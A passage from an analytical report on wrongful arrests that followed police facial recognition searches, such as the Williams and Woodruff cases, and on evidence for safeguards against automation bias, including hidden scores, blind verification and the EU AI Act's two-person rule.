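Coulson considered the result only "a viable candidate", someone the police should look into further. The report to Detroit police stated prominently that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause to arrest. It left out the score and the other candidates, and according to the complaint the police never asked for them. A displayed score therefore can't explain why the detectives trusted the match. They might have been more cautious had they known that the software had rated eight faces as more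 similar.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. He tried to show a line-up to someone who had been in the shop, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and the one employee he approached never took part. He turned instead to Katherine Johnston, who worked for Shinola's loss-prevention contractor and had seen the thief only on the security video.

The police told Johnston that facial recognition had already produced a match. On 30 July, she brought a still from the video and compared it with six photographs. Bussa, who knew which photograph showed Williams, was in the room. After seven minutes, Johnston picked Williams.

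Johnston's choice of Williams added almost nothing to the evidence, because she had compared a photograph of him with images from the same dark video that the software, Coulson and the second reviewer had used. The salesperson could have provided separate evidence, but the police never obtained it.

Kovera, an expert engaged by Williams's lawyers, also criticised how the police ran the line-up. She cites an experiment by Malpass and Devine in which witnesses to a staged act of vandalism saw a line-up without the vandal. When the instructions suggested that the vandal was there, 78 per cent of witnesses picked someone, compared with 33 per cent when they were told that he might not be. A detective told Johnston that the suspect might not be in the line-up, but by then she already knew about the match. Kovera also cites an experiment she ran with Greathouse, in which a witness's choice of the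 suspect was twice as informative when the person running the line-up did not know who the suspect was.

Two of her other criticisms are less convincing. She treats the seven minutes as a warning sign because, in earlier studies, the time that best separated accurate from inaccurate choices was never longer than 36 seconds. But those witnesses were relying on memory, and comparing photographs can reasonably take longer. She also argues that Williams was probably a better match than the fillers because the software had picked him. Williams may still have looked most like the thief, but Bussa used his current licence photograph, which the search had apparently not returned.

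Bussa requested a warrant the same day. He wrote that facial recognition had produced a "hit" and that Johnston had picked Williams from a line-up. According to the complaint, he did not mention that Johnston had not witnessed the theft, that she had known about the match, or that the probe image was poor. Police also had a number plate from thefts at other shops, which Bussa believed the same thief had probably committed. The plate had no connection with Williams, and Bussa left this out too.

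A sergeant with no experience of investigations approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it without receiving the video. Anyone who read the request could easily have thought that a computer and an eyewitness had separately identified the same man.

Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They had never checked where he was during the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit. When two detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in the picture. "I guess the computer got it wrong," one of them said, according to Criminal Legal News. The detectives had no authority to release him, so he waited about eight more hours to be released.

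Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later but kept the right to refile it. Criminal Legal News reports that they might have done so if a witness from the shop had identified him. Such a witness would at least have seen the thief, but would have been looking at a man whom police had found because he resembled the thief.

### When the witness was there

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 over a carjacking. They had run a facial recognition search on an image from petrol station video, which returned her photograph, and the victim picked her from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and according to the ACLU's brief, the detective saw immediately on meeting her in custody that she was the wrong person.

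The brief describes the search and the line-up as the only two steps that connected Woodruff with the crime. Unlike Johnston, the victim had been there, so the identification did not rely only on the same video. But the photograph was in the line-up because the software had found it similar to the suspect, so the look-alike problem remained.

In August 2025, federal judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed Woodruff's claim against the detective. According to Michigan Public (2025), Levy found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, and that the detective was not immediately aware of evidence ruling Woodruff out. The lawyer planned to appeal. The detective had relied on a witness identification as well as the facial recognition match, but this extra step did not protect Woodruff from arrest.

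### The known cases

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) investigated how American police use facial recognition matches. Best of AI's summary of the findings, also titled *Arrested by AI* (2025), reports that 15 of the 23 departments reviewed had arrested people based on a match without other evidence. These departments were in 12 states, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). In most of the cases, police did not check basic facts such as alibis and ignored evidence that contradicted the match.

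Police who arrest someone on a facial recognition match without other evidence do not always have the wrong person. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the Post identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested. The Post warned that these were "probably a small sample of the problem" because most departments do not have to disclose when they use the technology. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) notes that police had relied on problematic witness statements in six of the eight cases.

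The count of wrongful arrests has since risen to 14. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists cases in the United States from February 2019 to August 2025. It is by Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, which wants stricter limits on facial recognition. Most of the 14 people arrested are black, and at least seven were arrested after a witness picked them from a line-up that followed a search.

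There is no official register, so the total varies by source. The AI Incident Database also mentions Jason Vernau, whom Miami police reportedly jailed for three days in July 2024 over cheque fraud. He is not on the ACLU's list, and including him would bring the total to 15.

Yu and Wessler write that wrongful arrests are increasing, but their dates do not show a clear rise. They list between one and three arrests in every year from 2019 to 2025, with three in 2025. Recent years may be incomplete, however, because cases can take a long time to emerge. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Robert Williams's arrest was the first of its kind to become public, yet two people on their list were arrested before him. Kimberlee Williams, fourteenth on the list, was arrested in 2021.

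Kimberlee Williams's case also shows how investigators can lose track of where a name came from. In late 2019 and early 2020, someone posed as bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name.

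The bank's investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. The detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought they looked similar. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives neither tried to find out whether she could have been there nor investigated a name on a fraudulent cheque. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

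New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In July, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. Yu and Wessler write that police seem not to have checked whether she could have been at the scene of the crime. Police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess in August.

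The list does not cover other countries, but false matches cause harm there too. In London, police stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match triggered a live alert, though they did not arrest him.

These cases show that police have repeatedly arrested innocent people after a facial recognition search, without independent evidence against them. In Robert Williams's case, the search was also a cause of the arrest, since nothing else connected him with the theft and police would almost certainly never have suspected him without the search.

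It is harder to tell whether detectives trusted the matches because they came from a computer. In two of the three Maryland counties, the detectives had apparently not heard that software was involved, yet they also believed the identification. They might have treated a mistaken tip from a colleague in the same way.

There is even less evidence about displayed scores. According to Best of AI, one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The officer may have taken that figure from a screen, or he may just have meant that he was certain. Either way, he was wrong to treat the result as proof, but the phrase doesn't show that a displayed score made him certain.

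### "Only a lead"

Police usually respond that a match is only a lead and that investigators are responsible for what they do with it. Detroit police blamed Robert Williams's arrest on poor investigative work, not the technology, Cities Today reports. Craig called the work "sloppy". Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* interprets the Post's findings in much the same way. The county prosecutor, whose office had approved the warrant request, apologised and said the police investigation had not justified a charge, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

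There is a lot of truth in this. The police could probably have avoided Robert Williams's arrest by asking where he had been, and Kimberlee Williams's by checking whether she had travelled to Maryland. The software did not stop anyone from making these checks. Coulson had even told the detectives in the report that they needed to investigate further.

However, an investigator who is told that a match is "only a lead" still does not know what kind of further evidence to look for. If an informant names a suspect, a witness who picks him from a line-up provides a separate reason to suspect him. If the software selects him because his face resembles the culprit's, the witness's choice is much weaker evidence, because the witness may be responding to the same resemblance. A detective can sincerely treat the match as a lead, test it with a line-up, and become far too confident when the witness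 agrees. Phone records, a number plate or stolen goods would be a better test, because an innocent look-alike is no more likely than anyone else to be connected with them. Detroit has since changed its rules on what must follow a match.

Police can also point out that wrongful arrests happen without facial recognition. According to Kovera, Brandon Garrett's analysis of the first 200 people cleared by DNA evidence in the United States found mistaken eyewitness identifications in 79 per cent of the cases. She also cites studies of nearly 17,000 real witnesses, in which nearly 40 per cent of those who picked someone chose a filler. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that false or misleading forensic evidence has also contributed to more than 1,000 wrongful convictions.

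These figures show that investigations can also go wrong without facial recognition. They do not show that the software makes errors less common, and they cover convictions and witnesses' choices, whereas the 14 known cases are arrests. A line-up that follows a facial recognition search also carries the risk of a false match, in addition to the usual risk of a mistaken witness.

Correct identifications probably far outnumber the known mistakes. Police in England and Wales ran roughly 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024. If only 1 in 100 led them to the right person, that would be about 2,500 correct identifications. But we can't tell from the number of searches how many succeeded, or how many led to the arrest of someone innocent.

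The American figures are also incomplete. Police departments in 15 states gave the Post records of more than 1,000 investigations that used facial recognition over four years. Dividing the 14 known arrests by 1,000 would be wrong, because the arrests come from a longer period and from departments that may not have supplied records. Many mistakes probably stay hidden, since police routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software, according to the same records.

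Detroit could provide a better figure. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) in Robert Williams's case requires the police to audit every arrest or arrest warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Detroit police made three of the 14 known wrongful arrests during that period. The rate of wrongful arrest would be at least 1 in 100 if the audit covers 300 people, and at least 1 in 1,000 if it covers 3,000. To judge whether facial recognition makes wrongful arrests more likely, researchers would also need the rate for similar crimes in which police found the suspect another way.

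## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most proposed safeguards aim to make the reviewer's judgement more independent of the software's, because a reviewer who just repeats the software's answer can't catch its mistakes. Forensic scientists developed several of these safeguards for fingerprints, where errors are much rarer than with faces. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) cites an FBI study in which examiners had a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a false negative rate of 7.5 per cent. Facial examiners did far worse on candidate lists in White and colleagues' passport test, so safeguards that suit fingerprints still need testing on faces.

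### Hiding the score and shuffling the list

A force can hide the score so that it can't anchor the reviewer's impression. Stewart and Kukucka include this in the most cautious approach, along with removing biographical details and randomising the order of candidates, but they did not test any of these measures. Other experiments have compared face decisions with and without scores, and most found little difference in accuracy. On that evidence, hiding the scores would make little difference to accuracy. It might help more when the list doesn't contain the culprit, because any high score then belongs to an innocent person.

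The case for hiding a criminal record is stronger, because the record has no bearing on whether two faces match, yet it changed whom people accused. Dutch police already do something similar with fingerprints. According to Gibb and Riemen, the Dutch examiners see the print, a file number and a score, but no name, and do not handle marks from their own region. In live facial recognition, street officers can receive any safety warning after the operator has compared the faces.

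Hiding the score works less well for live alerts, because operators see an alert only when the system has declared a possible match. Without the score, they have just the "match" label.

Shuffling the list is meant to stop reviewers from favouring the top candidate and neglecting the rest. It only works if the scores are hidden too, because visible scores would reveal the original order. Stewart and Kukucka cite Gibb and Riemen as support for shuffling fingerprint lists, but the Dutch police are only considering the idea, and Gibb and Riemen write that it needs further research.

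Dror and Wertheim wrote that software makers could easily randomise the order of the list, but that it was "far from clear" they should. The ranking might help examiners more than it biases them, and their results don't show whether it does. The rise in false identifications on shuffled lists of 10 is based on only 16 errors, and there was no significant effect on lists of 20. In their last experiment, shuffling did not significantly change how often examiners missed the matching print (p = 0.57). The examiners also didn't know the order had been changed, so they had no reason to stop trusting the top position. Shuffling might work better if examiners were told about it.

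Shuffled lists also take longer to review. Suppose the right face comes first in 95 per cent of the lists that contain it, and is equally likely to be in any other position in the remaining 5 per cent. A reviewer who starts at the top of a ranked list of 50 finds it after 2.25 faces on average. In a shuffled list, the average is 25.5. People who search long lists of faces tend to end up guessing. A force could shuffle and show only the top five, which would reduce the average to three faces but miss nearly 5 per cent of the matches, and more with poor probe images.

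### Recording a judgement before the score appears

In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings after a database search returned his fingerprint. His print was remarkably similar to the one from the investigation. The official review, cited in *Biased and Biasing*, found that circular reasoning also contributed to the error. An examiner who has seen a suspect's clear print can start to see its features in a blurred mark that may not contain them.

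Linear Sequential Unmasking is a procedure for preventing this. The examiner analyses the mark before he sees anyone's print. The procedure then restricts how far he may change that analysis and requires him to document any changes, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. Dror and Kukucka (2021) presented the expanded version, in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, as a general approach to decision making. It also covers the order of other information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists its three criteria: experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. They should never receive information irrelevant to their task.

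For a candidate list, the procedure could work like this:

1. Someone other than the reviewer removes irrelevant details, such as criminal records.
2. The reviewer sees only the probe image. He records its quality and the features he can make out, such as a mole or the shape of an ear.
3. He sees the candidates without scores or ranks, and records which of them matches, if any, and how sure he is.
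4. The system shows him the scores and ranks. He may change his answer, but the log keeps both answers and his reason for the change.

The second step comes from fingerprint practice, while Stewart and Kukucka suggest the others for faces. The second step might have helped in Robert Williams's case. If the examiner, Jennifer Coulson, had first listed the details she could see in the dark still image, another reviewer could have checked whether they were there.

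The three criteria can imply different positions for the score. It is relevant, and it is objective in that the same software gives the same number every time, but it may also be strongly biasing. Stewart and Kukucka resolve this by saying that reviewers should see relevant but biasing information late and document its effect.

The evidence that the order matters is mixed. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports a study in which people judged the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. They tended to rely more on the context than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and those who had reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the context. The researchers suggest that order matters least when the main evidence is either very clear or contributes very little. A blurred security image may well contribute very little,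 in which case a reviewer could record an honest first answer and then abandon it after seeing the score.

Hua's and Mueller's teams had every participant judge the faces before seeing the system's output. Their experiments therefore don't show whether people decide better this way than when they see the faces and the output together.

The procedure takes staff time, and somebody has to control what each reviewer sees. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet to help laboratories with this. The procedure is harder to manage outside a laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the research, finds it unclear how investigators could apply the method there, and an operator in a van has even less time than a crime scene investigator.

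### Whether reviewers should see the score at all

Stewart and Kukucka would hide or delay the score so that the reviewer's opinion is based on the faces alone. If the score influences that opinion, an investigator who receives both may count the score twice.

Mueller and colleagues recommend the opposite, showing staff a graded score, for applied settings such as border control. Their participants answered "match" more readily when shown bare labels than when shown scores, and only the scores showed when the system was unsure. The researchers acknowledge that participants had nothing to gain or lose by their answers, and that officials who know the consequences of missing a false passport might be less inclined to accept every match. They also call for tests of their assumption that people easily understand a threshold of 0.5.

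The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Mueller and colleagues compared scores with labels, while Stewart and Kukucka would withhold any computer-generated measure until the reviewer has decided. A police force that removed the score but kept the "match" label would follow neither recommendation.

A reviewer should not know the system's output if an investigator will weigh the reviewer's opinion against it. But a reviewer who makes the final decision, as the operator of a live system often does, will make more mistakes if they can't use an informative score.

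Having reviewers judge a face before they see its score mostly meets both demands. Investigators get an opinion that the score for that face did not influence, and the reviewer still gets a warning when the score is close to the system's threshold. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study judged first and still used the scores to improve their answers and adjust their confidence.

It does not isolate each judgement completely. If Mueller and colleagues are right that earlier labels affected people's first ratings of later pairs, the system's results for previous faces can still influence a reviewer's initial judgement of the next one.

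Stewart and Kukucka accept that delaying the score would not necessarily prevent bias, though it would make the bias easier to see. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people often gave up correct answers when the system contradicted them. A force therefore needs a rule for cases in which a reviewer first says "different", then changes the answer to "same" after seeing the score. For example, it could ask a second reviewer to compare the faces without the score before anyone treats the candidate as a suspect.

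Another option is fusion, in which a formula combines the reviewer's first rating with the score. Phillips and colleagues, cited by Mueller and colleagues, argue that fusion works best when people and software make different mistakes. It could prevent the reviewer from deferring to the score too much or overruling it too often. But the formula would need reliable figures for how often each score is right in the force's own searches, and an officer might struggle to justify a stop he had personally judged a mistake.

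Judging the faces before seeing the match score is a sensible compromise in a retrospective search, because the reviewer has time and the candidate list need not include any verdict. It is a weaker compromise in live use, because the operator would still know that the system had raised an alert, even if the software hid the score until he had pressed "same" or "different". That step might take him only a second or two.

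### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

Police often ask a second person to confirm a match. Blind verification hides the first reviewer's answer from the second, so that it can't influence the second reviewer as a label would. Going by Curley and colleagues' results, even a more talented second reviewer would probably need this protection.

Gibb and Riemen describe how a fingerprint examiner handing a case to another may remark that it is an easy identification, or that the investigator has been promised a result before lunch. Rank adds to the pressure, since a junior examiner may hesitate to contradict a respected senior one.

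The Dutch fingerprint procedure is an example of thorough checking. One examiner starts the search and a second assesses the results. If the second finds no match, he adjusts the mark's recorded features and searches again, and a third examiner may then repeat the process. When one of them finds a match, two more examiners analyse the mark without access to each other's work. If those two disagree, three others may analyse it separately and then meet to discuss it. If they still can't agree, the most cautious opinion prevails. A difficult mark can therefore require eight examiners. Police often skip the last stage because they have already identified the same person from other fingerprints.

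Even this check is not completely blind, because the later examiners see only a print that a colleague has already put forward and can guess that he thought it matched. The reviewer who confirmed Coulson's choice of Williams similarly had only one face to assess. A force could hide the first reviewer's decision better by sending the second reviewer the whole list, or by mixing in pairs that the first had rejected.

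A second reviewer also helps less than if reviewers' errors were unrelated, because the same strangers tend to fool different people. Without labels, Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 70 per cent of true matches and 19 per cent of strangers. If two such people both had to agree, and their errors were unrelated, they would accept 49 per cent of true matches and about 4 per cent of strangers. But in Mueller and colleagues' first two experiments, the groups' average ratings of different-person pairs had a correlation of 0.88.

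If one stranger in five were a close look-alike who fooled 80 per cent of reviewers, and each of the others fooled only 4 per cent, one reviewer would accept about 19 per cent of the strangers. Two reviewers would both accept about 13 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. A facial recognition search picks out close look-alikes, so the benefit of a second reviewer might be even smaller in practice. Blind verification prevents one reviewer from influencing the other, but the same resemblance can still mislead both.

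### Adding faces that are known to be innocent

When a reviewer picks someone from a candidate list, police can't immediately tell whether the choice is wrong. Stewart and Kukucka quote the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells, who compare this kind of line-up to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They suggest adding similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they had already died, so that police would know a reviewer who picked one of them had made a mistake.

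These faces could also help a force estimate how many errors it would otherwise never discover. Suppose that 100 lists each contain five candidates from the search and five people known to be innocent. Reviewers pick a candidate from 40 lists and a known-innocent face from 12. If the innocent candidates look as much like the probe as the added faces do, about 12 of the 40 chosen candidates are probably innocent too. Investigators can't tell from this which 12 are innocent, but they can judge how much to trust a choice from these lists.

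The estimate depends on finding good look-alikes. A gallery of people who have died would probably be much smaller than the police gallery, so it would contain fewer of them. Reviewers would then reject the added faces more easily, and the force would underestimate its errors. Longer lists also take more time to review and can make people less accurate. Researchers have proposed the method for other kinds of forensic comparison, but Stewart and Kukucka cite no test of it on facial recognition lists.

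A force could use the same idea in live deployments by occasionally showing operators a deliberate false alert. This would measure how often they accept false alerts, and might keep them alert to mismatches when real ones are rare. The system would have to reveal each test as soon as operators responded, before they sent officers to stop anyone. Too many tests could make operators reject more genuine matches.

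### Instructions, training and records

Telling reviewers to ignore the score is the easiest safeguard, but they will already have read it, and neither the experiments nor the South Wales trials give much reason to rely on such an instruction. A force that doesn't want the score to affect the decision should remove it from the screen.

A reminder that the culprit may not be on the list is more promising. Stewart and Kukucka take the idea from eyewitness line-ups, where such instructions reduce the pressure to choose someone. The reminder gives reviewers useful information without requiring them to forget anything. Stewart and Kukucka also recommend showing candidates one at a time, but Naser and colleagues' results don't support this, since people did at least as well overall with a grid.

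Training can mean teaching people to compare faces, to understand the software or to resist bias, and the evidence for each differs. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of training in face comparison as small and inconsistent. They also cite a study by van den Eeden and colleagues in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Experience helps only if people find out whether they were right, and a reviewer who rejects a correct match may never learn of the mistake.

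Choosing reviewers who are already good at comparing faces may help more. In Mueller and colleagues' label group, people who were more accurate without the system also gained a larger share of the improvement open to them when they used it (r = 0.37). Their answers to a questionnaire about trust in AI had no detectable connection with how closely they followed the system's advice, so a force could not easily use such a questionnaire to identify staff who rely on the system too much.

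Training should be better at correcting simple misunderstandings. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence, but roughly a third of officers in an inspection of British forces were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a related Home Office survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, so the true share could be different. According to figures that Stewart and Kukucka cite, 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training.

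Recording how often reviewers overrule the system would show whether the human check has any effect. In 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee that police should monitor this and record the circumstances in which users departed from the system's advice, according to Computer Weekly. An operator who approved every alert might be deferring to the software, or the alerts might all have been correct.

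A useful log would include the score, the reviewer's answers before and after seeing it, and the person's confirmed identity, if known. Identity is hard to confirm after a reviewer rejects a match, and a good system makes so few errors that collecting enough of them would take years. Test alerts with known answers would give results sooner. Comparing the reviewer's two answers would show how often the score changed their mind.

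### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule its output and remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

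The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police use of facial recognition could therefore be exempt. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk systems would now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with the earlier date applying to biometric identification.

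Knowing about automation bias is weak protection by itself, since people who had been warned about wrong labels still followed them. The two-person rule has a better basis, but it would work best if the second person did not know the first one's answer. The Article requires separate verification but does not specify this. Two officers who see the same alert and score could verify it separately and still make the same mistake.

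The 2024 settlement between Robert Williams and Detroit deals more with what happens after the reviewer has chosen a face. Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. They may hold such a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence connects the person with the crime. Officers must also receive training on the technology's risks.

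The argument for this rule is strong because a witness may respond to the same likeness as the software, but researchers haven't yet measured the rule's effect. Suppose a candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being guilty after the search, and phone records then place him near the crime. If such records are 20 times as likely for a guilty man as for an innocent one, the chance rises to 69 per cent. In the earlier example, a line-up alone raised the chance only from 10 to 14 per cent. The drawback is that police will have to drop some correct leads because they can't find other supporting evidence.

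In Britain, police policy requires a person to check each live alert. For retrospective searches, an inspection covered by Biometric Update found that some forces had no local policy and relied on limited national guidance. Investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. The rule that a match is not identification evidence is sound, but it can protect people only if officers know it and look for other evidence.

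The government plans to replace this patchwork with a specific law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and received 13,845 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that the King's Speech in May 2026 confirmed the framework would be part of the Police Reform Bill.

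Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government's response promises an independent oversight body with the power to pause deployments. Forces will have to show independent test results indicating that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. The new regulator will consult on a code of practice. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the law and which only in the code, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached".

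These measures mostly concern when police may use the technology and how well the software performs. Testing the algorithm for bias is worthwhile because operators can't be misled by false matches they never see. But an algorithm can pass the test while the operators who check its alerts accept most of its remaining errors. The code of practice could address this by requiring forces to record an operator's first judgement before showing the score, and to test operators with matches already known to be correct or false.
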